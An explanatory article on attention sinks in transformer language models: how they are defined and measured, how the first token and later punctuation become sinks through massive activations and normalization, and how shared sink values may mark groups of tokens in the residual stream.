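# How attention sink tokens shape information routing in transformer residual streams

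## Attention, the residual stream and attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives much more attention than its meaning would explain. Sinks occur in transformers, the neural networks behind large language models and many image models. In a language model, the sink is usually a token with almost no content, such as the marker at the start of the text or a full stop. Qiu and colleagues found that a model with fifteen billion parameters gave 46.7 percent of its attention to the first token, averaged across all layers (cited in Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*). *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies of the effect and lists the functional role of sinks among the underexplored questions.

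### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. Many models also put a special start token in front. The model converts each token into a vector and runs these vectors through a stack of layers. The vectors are hundreds of numbers long in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network (or MLP), which works on each token separately.

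Both parts produce a vector for every token and add it to the token's existing vector. This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all previous layers. The paper treats the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and every layer reads from it and writes to it.

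Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so whatever layer 3 adds to a token is still part of the sum at layer 17, unless a layer in between adds something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. Information that isn't cancelled remains available to every later layer, which matters a good deal for sinks.

### One attention head

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, each adding its own output to the residual stream. Mistral-7B, a widely studied open model with seven billion parameters, has 1,024 heads in all. Write $x_i$ for the residual vector of token $i$. (Most models rescale this vector before a head reads it; the formulas leave that step out.) The head first computes three shorter vectors from it, using learned matrices:

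$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

These are the query, the key and the value. The head compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$ that $i$ can see, and a function called softmax turns the resulting scores into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. The weights decide how much of each value goes into the output, which a fourth matrix converts back to the size of the residual stream:

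$$o_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + o_i$$

Saying that token $i$ "attends to" token $j$ means only that $A_{ij}$ is large. Elhage and colleagues stress that queries and keys determine where a head takes information from, while the value and output matrices determine what information it takes. A large weight therefore identifies the token a vector came from, but not the vector's size or direction.

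Sinks are possible partly because the attention weights in each row sum to one. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a head whose scores are all −10 produces the same weights as a head whose scores are all zero. If token 100 matches nothing in the text, the head still gives each of the 100 visible tokens a weight of 1/100 and adds the average of their values, which may well be noise, to the residual stream. A head's output can be close to zero only if the values cancel one another or most of the weight goes to a token whose value is itself close to zero.

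The other property holds for causal models, which generate text from left to right. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, write this as a mask that adds minus infinity to the score of every later token, which makes that token's weight exactly zero. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is 1 in every head of every layer, and its residual vector never depends on the rest of the prompt. Every other token can attend to it. Image models usually have no such mask, so all their tokens can attend to one another.

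### Two definitions of a sink

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, define a sink relative to a set of tokens. A token $s$ is an $\epsilon$-sink for the set $I$ if

$$A_{is} \ge 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } I$$

With $\epsilon = 0$ the sink takes all the attention of every token in the set; with $\epsilon = 0.2$ it takes at least 80 percent from each of them. The definition is strict, since one token that attends elsewhere is enough to break it for that set. Most measurements on trained models use a softer quantity, the average incoming attention. For the token at position $k$ in a text of $T$ tokens, Gu and colleagues compute

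$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T-k+1} \sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{ik}$$

which averages over the tokens that are able to see $k$. They say that a head has a sink at $k$ when $\alpha_k$ exceeds 0.3. (They call this threshold $\epsilon$ as well, so in their paper a larger $\epsilon$ makes the test stricter, whereas in the definition above it makes the test looser.)

This invented example shows how the two definitions relate. Each row gives one token's weights in a single head for the text "The rain. We left", preceded by a start token.

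| Attending token | start | The | rain | full stop | We | left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1.00 | – | – | – | – | – |
| The | 0.90 | 0.10 | – | – | – | – |
| rain | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | – | – | – |
| full stop | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.85 | – | – |
| We | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.05 | – |
| left | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| **Average incoming** | **0.50** | **0.04** | **0.04** | **0.84** | **0.04** | **0.05** |

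The dashes mark entries removed by the causal mask, and every row sums to one. Both the start token and the full stop pass the 0.3 test. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the start token is a sink for the first three tokens and the full stop is a sink for the last three, but neither is a sink for all six. Only the individual rows show this split, because the start token would also average 0.50 if each of the five tokens after it gave it a weight of 0.40.

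Researchers use very different criteria for sinks, so percentages from different papers are hard to compare. With the 0.3 test on texts of 64 tokens, Gu and colleagues found a first-token sink in 99 percent of the heads of LLaMA3-8B and 77 percent of the heads of GPT2-XL. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports a share of 52 to 81 percent in three models of the one-billion-parameter class. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, found that about 60 percent of all attention in Mistral-7B goes to sinks, and 84 percent in layer 2. But he defines sinks broadly, counting the first 64 positions of each 2,048-token passage, every line break, and any other token with more than 5 percent of the attention. Su and colleagues give a much stricter criterion, which requires a token's total incoming attention to exceed the average by a large factor, for instance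 1,000. Each row of attention weights sums to one, so that average is always exactly one, and with a factor of 1,000 no token can pass in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer.

### How researchers found sinks

The name comes from an engineering problem. When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and this store keeps growing during a long conversation. One remedy is a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent tokens. In MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, Guangxuan Xiao recounts trying this during an internship at Meta in the summer of 2023. The models began to produce nonsense as soon as the first tokens of the text left the window.

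*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) measured the failure by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts the next token well. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B with a window of the latest 1,024 tokens had a perplexity of 5,158. Permanently keeping the first four tokens, along with the latest 1,020, lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks still gave 5.60, so the improvement depended on the tokens' position and hardly at all on their meaning. Maps of the attention weights in Llama-2-7B showed heavy attention to the start of the text in nearly every layer above the bottom two.

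They attribute sinks to the two properties described above. Softmax requires a token to distribute its attention even when it matches nothing in the text, and the earliest tokens are visible to almost all the others, so they are the easiest for training to turn into the default destination. Xiao took the word "sink" from graph theory, where it means a node with edges leading in and none leading out. Taken literally, the analogy implies that nothing comes back out of the token, which later researchers dispute. The literal reading had a precedent in earlier work on BERT, a language model from 2018, which MIT HAN Lab cites. BERT's heads put much of their attention on separator tokens and full stops, and the researchers who observed this interpreted it as a way of doing nothing.

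### Sinks beyond the first token

Xiao and colleagues had described sinks only at the start of the text. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks*, looked for them at every position. They ran Llama2-7B-chat on 100 samples from each of 18 datasets and counted a sink each time a token received more than five times the average attention. The start token accounted for 48.2 percent of these sinks, full stops for 28.5 percent and line breaks for 18.9 percent. The sinks at tokens other than the start token appeared mostly in the middle layers.

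The first token is a sink in practically every prompt. Gu and colleagues found this even when they fed models random strings of tokens. They report an exception in Mistral and LLaMA models, where the sink disappears if the text consists of a single repeated token. All positions then have identical residual vectors, so attention spreads out over them. Whether any later tokens are sinks, and which ones, depends on the text.

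This difference also affects what information a sink can pass on. If the text always opens with the same start token, that token's value in a given head is the same in every prompt, because the token attends only to itself. A full stop at position 40 has taken in information from the 39 tokens before it, so its value can vary with the text. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) make the same distinction in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, the February 2025 version of a paper whose account of sinks is central to what follows. They suggest that earlier explanations, in which sinks act as a constant bias or switch heads off, are correct for the first token, and they offer their own explanation for later sinks.

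Sinks can also be classified by depth in the network, and this classification does not match the first. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, call a sink primary if it forms in the same early layer as the first-token sink and lasts through the rest of the network. Secondary sinks form in middle layers and last for 2 to 22 layers. In DeepSeek-14B, for example, the tokens at positions 1,120 and 2,768 of one text looked ordinary until layer 22 and then became sinks. Primary sinks can also form at tokens other than the first, and Wong and colleagues found one at the eleventh token in LLaMA2-7B-Chat. Secondary sinks appeared in the Qwen models but not in several of the other families that the team examined.

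### Massive activations and outlier features

Sinks tend to occur with extreme numbers in the residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these numbers massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. Their working definition is a single number in a token's residual vector whose magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the layer's median magnitude. In LLaMA2-7B they found at most four such numbers among about 40,000, the largest around 2,600 against a median of 0.2. These always appeared in the same two coordinates, and only at the start token and the first full stop or line break. From the next layer on, most of the attention went to those tokens. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) still describe massive activations as pervasive in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*.

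The tokens that have massive activations vary even between two sizes of one model. Sun and colleagues found them only at the start token in LLaMA2-13B, while in LLaMA2-70B they also occurred at commas and at words such as "and" and "of". A token's type does not always determine whether it has a massive activation, either. In Oskin's measurements on Mistral-7B, the residual vector of the first line break was 712 times as long as the median token's, while those of the second and third line breaks were of ordinary length.

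Massive activations are easy to confuse with outlier features, which are whole coordinates that are unusually large across many tokens. In *LLM.int8()*, a paper on storing models at lower numerical precision, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) required an outlier feature to have a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25 percent of layers and at 6 percent of token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, they counted about 150,000 such values per sequence, all in six coordinates. Sun and colleagues applied a similar test to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B and found 10 and 25 outlier features, none of which shared a coordinate with a massive activation. Zhang and colleagues use "outlier feature" more loosely, for any coordinate that is consistently much larger than the rest across tokens.

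A token with a very large residual vector can still have a small value, because the head rescales the vector before computing the value from it. Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B, the first token's keys and values are much smaller than average, even though its residual vector is much larger than those of other tokens.

The attention table above also leaves out the values. Suppose the full stop in the example has a value of zero. Then "We" and "left" spend more than 80 percent of their attention on it and get nothing from it, so the head barely changes either of them. Now suppose the output matrix converts the full stop's value into a sizeable vector $u$. With the same attention weights, the head adds $0.84u$ to "We" and $0.82u$ to "left", and the two tokens then share a component that "The" and "rain" lack. Fesser and colleagues call the first case a no-op and the second a broadcast.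 Sources differ on whether sinks pass something on. MIT HAN Lab describes sinks as "places to park unused attention", whereas Zhang and colleagues hold that the later sinks put a shared mark on the tokens that attend to them.

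## How a token becomes a sink

The computation that draws attention to a token also shapes its value vector, so how a sink forms partly determines whether it passes anything on. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token becomes a sink in four steps. Early attention layers give it a slightly unusual vector, and a feed-forward network amplifies this difference into a massive activation. Normalization then gives the token almost the same key in every prompt. Finally, many heads produce queries that point towards that key.

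### Why the first token stands out

Almost any token becomes a sink if it comes first. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed every vocabulary entry of seven models at the first position. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 entries developed a massive activation there, and the share was above 98 percent in all seven models. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training. At later positions, the same entries rarely developed massive activations.

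Because of the causal mask, each head gives the first token only its own value, while every later token receives an average of several values. Averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, estimate the effect with a simple model. Suppose that all values have length one and the same cosine similarity $\alpha$ with a common direction, and otherwise differ at random. A token that gives weight $p_j$ to token $j$ then receives a vector $c$ with

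$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_j p_j^2$$

The sum of the squared attention weights is 1 for the first token and $1/n$ for a token that spreads its attention evenly over $n$ tokens. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the first token's output has length 1, and the output of a token that averages ten values has length of about 0.57. The measured difference is smaller in Llama-3.1-8B without a start token, where the first attention layer's output had a length of 0.87 at the first position, 0.73 at the fifth and 0.59 at the 65th.

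Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, tested whether the lack of averaging causes sinks. In Llama-2-7B they prevented the token at index 10 from attending to any earlier token, and it became a sink. In a second experiment they left the mask alone and moved the token's attention output $o$ away from the average output $\mu$:

$$o' = \mu + \lambda\,(o - \mu)$$

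The token received more attention as $\lambda$ increased. Both ways of creating a sink also worked in Llama-3-8B. Multiplying the whole output by $\lambda$ did not create a sink, which counts against Peng and colleagues' model, where length alone is the signal. This result fits better with the separate observation that the first token's attention output keeps a stable direction across prompts because nothing is mixed into it.

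The averaging account also explains the exception mentioned earlier, that a text made of one repeated token has no sink. Averaging identical values gives the same value, so every position looks like the first.

A start token helps a sink form, but most models can form one without it. When Peng and colleagues removed it from Llama-3.2-1B, the share of heads with a first-token sink fell from 90 to 79 percent. Almost all of the loss was in the first two layers. From the third layer on, the share was 92 percent with the start token and 91 percent without it. Peng and colleagues use the name P0-Sink Circuit for the two layers that pick out the first position and amplify its vector. In Mistral-7B, removing the start token cut the share from 87 to 2 percent, so this model depends on the start token itself. They attribute this to training with a sliding window, in which the first token soon falls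 outside the window, but leave a detailed investigation to future work.

### From a small difference to a massive activation

The feed-forward networks in these models multiply two projections of their input, entry by entry:

$$F(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot W_{\text{up}}h\big)$$

SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that it barely alters the numbers for tokens that are about to develop massive activations, so the network's output is close to quadratic in its input. For each coordinate $k$ where a massive activation appears, the output is approximately

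$$F_k(h) \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

where $s$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda_k$ is a very large constant. Doubling the part of the input that lies along $s$ quadruples the output. All the affected coordinates have nearly the same $s$, which is why they become extreme together and in fixed proportions. For the first token, attention amounts to one fixed linear map of the token's own vector, and in trained models this map turns almost any vector towards $s$.

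Li and colleagues traced the same step to individual weights. In the second layer of Llama-2-7B, a few neurons in the feed-forward network have exceptionally large weights. One of them, number 7890, responds strongly to the first token and hardly at all to the others. Its output weights are close to zero except at a few coordinates of the residual stream, so it writes its large output almost entirely into those coordinates.

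The jump takes place in one or two layers, around the second layer in Llama 2 7B and the seventh in Qwen3 8B. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines it in Qwen3-4B, where the feed-forward network of layer 7 produces most of the increase and the preceding normalization regulates its size. Sinks appear in the next layer. Qwen3-4B has no start token, yet after layer 7 the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction whatever the prompt.

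The massive activation then stays in the residual stream. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the middle layers add values to the same coordinates that are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. One or more of the last layers then add values of similar size and opposite sign to the massive activation, which cancels it before the model makes its prediction.

### From a massive activation to a fixed key

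A head never sees these extreme numbers directly. Before each attention layer, the model divides a token's vector by its root mean square. For a vector with $m$ coordinates,

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_i x_i^2}}$$

When a token has a massive activation, normalization shrinks the rest of its vector. For example, an invented vector roughly like those in Llama-2-7B might have 4,096 coordinates, with one at 2,600 and the rest at 0.2. Its root mean square is about 40.6, so normalization turns the 2,600 into 64 and each 0.2 into 0.005. In an ordinary token whose coordinates are all 0.2, each would become 1, about 200 times larger. Models also multiply each coordinate by a learned scale factor. After this step, Li and colleagues measured 1.26 in the largest coordinate of the first token in Llama-2-7B and an average magnitude of 0.005 elsewhere.

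If coordinate $c$ dominates the normalized vector, the key is close to a multiple of a single column of the key matrix:

$$k \approx \pm\sqrt{m}\,\gamma_c\,W_K[:,c]$$

Here $\gamma_c$ is the learned scale factor. Everything on the right-hand side comes from the model's weights, and the text affects at most the sign. When several coordinates dominate, the key is a nearly fixed combination of several columns. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that tokens with massive activations end up with almost parallel vectors, and that their keys usually lie in one or two dimensions of the head.

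The same reasoning applies to the value vector. If the first token and a later full stop both have massive activations, a head passes on almost the same vector from each, unless its value matrix nearly ignores the dominant coordinates. This is a problem for any theory in which different sinks have different effects on the tokens that attend to them.

A fixed key attracts attention only if the queries match it. The attention score between a query and a key depends on their lengths and the angle between them. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key in LLaMA3-8B is short but gets high scores because it forms a small angle with most queries. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in heads with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the sink's key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, while in heads without a sink the two distances are about equal. Li and colleagues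 found that when the sink's key lined up with the main direction of a head's query weight matrix, nearly every token had a positive score with the sink.

The sink's score must be well above the others. Suppose a token attends to 1,000 tokens, and all except the sink have equal scores. The sink gets 80 percent of the attention if its score, after division by $\sqrt{d}$, exceeds theirs by $\ln(4 \times 999)$, or about 8.3.

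Models develop sinks gradually during training. Peng and colleagues trained models of about one billion parameters with and without a start token. With a start token, 36 percent of heads had a first-token sink after 20 billion tokens and 77 percent after 100 billion. Without one, the figures were 10 and 80 percent. They suggest that sinks form more slowly at first without a start token because the first position must also learn to predict the second token from whichever token comes first.

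### GPT-2 builds its sink from other parts

GPT-2, a model from 2019, has a separate learned vector $p_i$ for each position, which it adds to the token's embedding. Its heads also add a learned bias $b$ to every query, which splits the score into two parts:

$$(W_Q x_i + b)\cdot k_j = (W_Q x_i)\cdot k_j + b \cdot k_j$$

The last term does not depend on $i$, so it raises the score of token $j$ equally for every token that can attend to it. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) found that in the smallest GPT-2, this term is much larger for the first token than for any other. The first feed-forward network turns the position vector $p_1$ into a vector with massive activations. The key matrices then turn these activations into a key that points in the direction of the bias.

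The tests used 300 texts of 40 tokens each, changing one part of the computation at a time and measuring how much attention the second half of the text gave to the first token. With nothing changed, this was 56 percent, averaged over layers 4 to 11. It fell to 25 percent when the query biases were set to zero and to 28 percent when the feed-forward networks were skipped. Zeroing the three key-matrix columns that read the massive activations lowered it to 37 percent, while zeroing three random columns had no effect. Swapping the processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 lowered it to 3.5 percent. Swapping the raw position vectors at the same point or deleting the first token's embedding made almost no difference. The sink in GPT-2 therefore depends on the position signal after the first feed-forward network has processed it, and hardly at all on which token comes first.

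However, none of these parts is necessary for sinks in general. Ran-Milo and colleagues point to strong sinks in some models without query biases, in others without feed-forward networks, and in others without position encodings. They conclude that sinks form during training from whatever parts the architecture has, which is consistent with proofs that some tasks require a sink. A fix aimed at one circuit may therefore fail in another model.

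### Sinks without massive activations

*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) compares the layers at which massive activations and sinks appear. The sharpest rise in the first token's residual vector comes two layers before the sharpest rise in attention in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. We would expect this order if massive activations cause sinks, but it leaves open whether sinks could form without them.

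Sun, Canziani and colleagues addressed that question by training variants of a seven-billion-parameter Llama-style model, mostly on 100 billion tokens each. Their sink ratio is the share of heads in which a token in the first half of a 64-token text passes the 0.3 test.

| Variant | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
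| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Normalization replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Feed-forward networks replaced by attention | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The three changes to normalization reduced the largest activation by 86 to 98 percent and left the sinks in place, without worsening perplexity. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that massive activations and sinks occur together largely because of how current transformers normalize. These models normalize each layer's input but not the residual stream itself, so extreme values can build up there, and the next normalization turns them into a fixed vector from which the model can make a fixed key. The model with the bounded function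 can't make a fixed key this way, but it still uses the first token as a sink, and how it does so remains unclear.

The last row appears to show massive activations with few sinks. This evidence is weaker because the test texts were 64 tokens long, and the model was never trained to predict tokens that early in a text. The experiments also show only what a model can learn under a different design. In the GPT-2 tests, cutting the massive activations off from the keys removed a third of the attention to the first token, so GPT-2 does rely on them.

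During training, sinks may even cause massive activations. A sink affects the output of every token that attends to it, so it also collects a training signal from all of them. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, argue that massive activations regulate this concentrated signal. The mathematics of normalization makes this plausible. Peng and colleagues show that when training changes a vector $x$ by a small amount, the normalized vector changes by only

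$$\frac{\delta x_\perp}{r(x)}$$

where $\delta x_\perp$ is the part of the change at right angles to $x$ and $r(x)$ is the root mean square. A very large vector therefore keeps its direction more easily. Chen and Yao weakened the training signal that passes through the values without altering the attention scores. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), this suppressed the massive activations while the sinks persisted.

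### Query-key normalization

Some recent models also normalize the queries and keys to a standard length before the head compares them. This need not prevent sinks, because the first token's key in LLaMA3-8B is short to begin with, and rescaling it does not change its angle to the queries. In the September 2025 revision of their paper, now titled *Attention Sinks*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan report that sinks are just as prevalent in models with query-key normalization.

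In a head with 128 dimensions, normalized queries and keys each have length $\sqrt{128}$. After division by $\sqrt{128}$, their dot product can lie anywhere between −11.3 and 11.3, even without learned scale factors. This range leaves room for the gap of 8.3 from the earlier example.

### Sinks that form in the middle layers

Every later token can attend to the first one, so to split a prompt into several groups, each with its own sink, a model also needs sinks at later positions. Wong and colleagues studied the secondary sinks that form in middle layers. They used DeepSeek-14B, a Qwen model further trained on reasoning, to write solutions to problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and the Math dataset, then fed these texts into models from 11 families.

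They first located sinks by attention weight and found that the sinks' residual vectors all pointed in roughly the same direction as the first token's. They then identified sinks by this similarity alone, requiring a cosine above 0.95. This method is fast, but it can't detect a sink whose residual vector points in another direction.

In 30 AIME solutions, DeepSeek-14B had 75 secondary sinks, all formed in layer 22. The feed-forward network in that layer turns these tokens into sinks, as an early-layer network does with the first token. Its input vectors for these tokens had little in common with the first token's vector, but its outputs were almost parallel to it. Wong and colleagues broke down the inputs of 250 sink tokens into their main directions of variation and fed the strongest ones into the network individually. The network mapped each of them to the sink direction.

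The selection takes place before layer 22. By layer 19, the future sinks had already formed a cluster separate from other tokens with little meaning. When Wong and colleagues replaced a future sink's activations with those of an average token, the sink often failed to appear, and later replacements prevented it more often.

A secondary sink is stronger when the feed-forward network writes a longer vector. The sink's share of attention, relative to the first token's, rises linearly with the logarithm of the vector's length, and the sink also lasts for more layers. Both results fit the account of normalization above, since a longer vector suppresses more of the token's other content and later layers need to add more to change its direction.

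The first token's share of attention dips in the middle layers and is lowest at about the depth where secondary sinks appear. Wong and colleagues suggest that the secondary sinks compensate for the dip. Their only evidence is this match in depth, and they don't report whether the first token regains attention when a secondary sink fails to form.

Secondary sinks fall into levels, defined by the layer where a sink begins and the number of layers it lasts. QwQ-32B has three levels and Qwen3-14B has six. Sinks are concentrated in a few levels in most of the larger models and more scattered in smaller ones. In the same 30 texts, QwQ-32B had 38 secondary sinks, Qwen3-14B had 7,662 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B had 95,854. One or two sinks per text, as in QwQ-32B, could divide a long solution into a few parts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averages more than 3,000 per text, so any such parts would have to be very small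 or overlap heavily.

Wong and colleagues also suspect that secondary sinks support reasoning, because Qwen2-7B had only 7 of them, while Qwen2-Math-7B, which had extra training on mathematics, had 68,709. But the two models use different settings for encoding position. And Qwen2.5-14B had 87 secondary sinks, slightly more than the 75 in DeepSeek-14B, even though DeepSeek-14B had additional training on reasoning.

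### Which later tokens become sinks

Sun, Canziani and colleagues offer a partial explanation of how punctuation tokens become sinks. The embeddings of full stops and line breaks are nearly parallel to the learned scale factors in the normalization step, so these tokens have unusually large vectors after it. In the early layers, such a token then attends mostly to itself in many heads, whatever came before it. It therefore receives its own value with little mixed in, much as the first token does, and the same feed-forward network amplifies the result.

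That makes punctuation a likely candidate, but it doesn't explain why one punctuation mark becomes a sink and another doesn't. All line breaks in a text have the same embedding, yet in Oskin's measurements on Mistral-7B only the first of three had an enormous residual vector. The difference must come from the context, but none of these studies explains how.

It is no clearer why particular tokens become secondary sinks. The digit 1 accounted for 14 percent of secondary sinks in Qwen3-14B and 18 percent in DeepSeek-14B. Wong and colleagues describe these tokens as semantically uninformative, which is doubtful for digits in a mathematical solution. Their clusters show that the model has separated future sinks from similar tokens by layer 19, but they don't show which property of the text separates them.

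Position encoding may affect which tokens become sinks. Many models encode position by rotating queries and keys through an angle that grows along the text. According to an earlier theory cited by Wong and colleagues, slower rotation weakens the first token's advantage and lets other tokens become secondary sinks. Several Qwen models fit this prediction, but CodeLlama has no secondary sinks even though it rotates as slowly as most of them.

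## How attending to the same sink marks a group of tokens

When many tokens attend to the same sink, the head adds nearly the same vector to each of them. This vector marks them as a group only if the tokens outside the group receive something different. If every token in the text receives it, they all shift together and the differences between them stay the same.

### The sink's part and the remainder

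A head's output for a token is a weighted sum of values, so it splits into what the sink contributes and what everything else contributes. From here on, $v_j$ stands for the value of token $j$ after the output matrix has converted it to the size of the residual stream. For a sink $s$,

$$o_i = A_{is}v_s + r_i, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \ne s} A_{ij}v_j$$

The split is exact for any token $s$. For a sink it is also informative, because the weights in the remainder $r_i$ add up to only $1 - A_{is}$. If $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value, then

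$$\|r_i\| \le (1 - A_{is})\,V_{\max}$$

Suppose the sink takes 80 percent of the attention. It then contributes a vector of length $0.8\|v_s\|$ to the output, and the other tokens together contribute a vector of length at most $0.2\,V_{\max}$. The sink's contribution is guaranteed to be larger only if its value vector is more than a quarter as long as the longest one. Many first-token sinks have short value vectors, so a large attention weight doesn't guarantee that the sink dominates the output.

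The bound describes the worst case, in which all the other values have the maximum length and point the same way. Values that point in many directions would largely cancel. *Contribution Weights* (2026) argues that this cancellation is incomplete, because the values of ordinary tokens lean towards a common direction $\hat\mu$. Many small weights then add up to a noticeable push along $\hat\mu$, even when none of the tokens involved is relevant. The paper's hypothesis is that the sink's value counteracts this push. It writes the value as

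$$v_s = a\hat\mu + b\hat u$$

where $\hat u$ is at right angles to $\hat\mu$. Suppose a token gives the sink 80 percent of its attention and the other values average one unit along $\hat\mu$. The remainder is then $0.2\hat\mu$, and a sink value with $a = -0.25$ cancels it exactly. The output that is left is $0.8b\hat u$. A sink could therefore cancel noise and mark tokens at the same time, with the mark lying along $\hat u$. When the sink's value was set to zero in one head, all of the head's small outputs fell into a narrow cone around $\hat\mu$. That supports the cancelling role, but it leaves open whether the part along $\hat u$ separates some tokens from others.

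Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, write the same split for a whole set of sinks $S$:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \in S} A_{ij}v_j + \sum_{j \notin S} A_{ij}v_j$$

They studied Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that processes video, audio and text, and they interpret the first sum as a bias, a fixed vector that the head adds to every token. This fits their model, in which they typically found one dominant sink per layer. With several sinks, the first sum is the same for all tokens only if the tokens divide their attention among the sinks in the same proportions or the sinks have equal values. Otherwise the sum varies from token to token, which is necessary for it to distinguish groups of tokens.

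### The rank of the update

If we stack the outputs of one head as the rows of a matrix $O$, the split becomes

$$O = a_s v_s^\top + EV$$

Here $a_s$ is the column of attention weights on the sink, $E$ contains all the other weights, and $V$ contains the values. Every row of the first term is a multiple of $v_s$, so that term has rank one. Fesser and colleagues prove that if the sink takes at least $1 - \epsilon$ of every token's attention, no row of $O$ differs from the rank-one term by more than $\epsilon V_{\max}$.

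In practice they measure this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values of $O$ divided by the largest of them:

$$\text{sr}(O) = \frac{\|O\|_F^2}{\|O\|_2^2}$$

It equals one when all rows are multiples of a single vector, and two when two perpendicular directions carry equal amounts.

The result covers a sink that dominates the attention of every token. A later sink in a causal model can't do that, because the tokens before it give it a weight of zero. But the same argument works for any subset of the rows. If one group of tokens attends to $s$ and the rest attend to $t$, then

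$$O \approx a_s v_s^\top + a_t v_t^\top$$

and the rank is close to two, unless the two values are parallel or one of them is close to zero.

### When the shared vector separates tokens

Take two tokens $i$ and $j$ that both attend to $s$. After the head adds its output, the difference between them is

$$x_i' - x_j' = (x_i - x_j) + (A_{is} - A_{js})\,v_s + (r_i - r_j)$$

If two tokens give the sink equal weight and the rest of their attention output is negligible, the difference between their residual streams is unchanged. The sink's value cancels, even if it is very large.

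Fesser and colleagues state this for all tokens at once. They use the centred variance, the average squared distance of the tokens from their mean vector:

$$\mathcal{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|x_i - \bar x\|^2$$

For a sink that takes at least $1-\epsilon$ of every token's attention, the variance $\mathcal{V}'$ after the update satisfies

$$\mathcal{V}' \le \mathcal{V} + 2\|v_s\|\sqrt{\mathcal{V}\,\text{Var}(A_s)} + \|v_s\|^2\,\text{Var}(A_s) + O(\epsilon)$$

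where $\text{Var}(A_s)$ is the variance of the weights that the tokens give the sink. Weights that all lie between 0.8 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.1, so a strong sink common to all tokens has limited room to spread them apart. If the weights are all equal and the sink takes all the attention, the variance doesn't change at all.

The situation is different if token $i$ attends to $s$ and token $j$ attends to another sink $t$:

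$$x_i' - x_j' \approx (x_i - x_j) + A_{is}v_s - A_{jt}v_t$$

When the attention weights are close to one, the head adds about $v_s - v_t$ to the difference between any token that attends to sink $s$ and any token that attends to sink $t$. If token $j$ attends to no sink, its ordinary head output replaces $A_{jt}v_t$. For the head to mark the groups, their tokens must therefore differ in which sink they attend to, if any, and the sinks must have different values. The difference must also be large compared with how much the tokens already vary in that direction. This may be easy in a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, because even a short vector stands out along a direction in which the tokens hardly vary.

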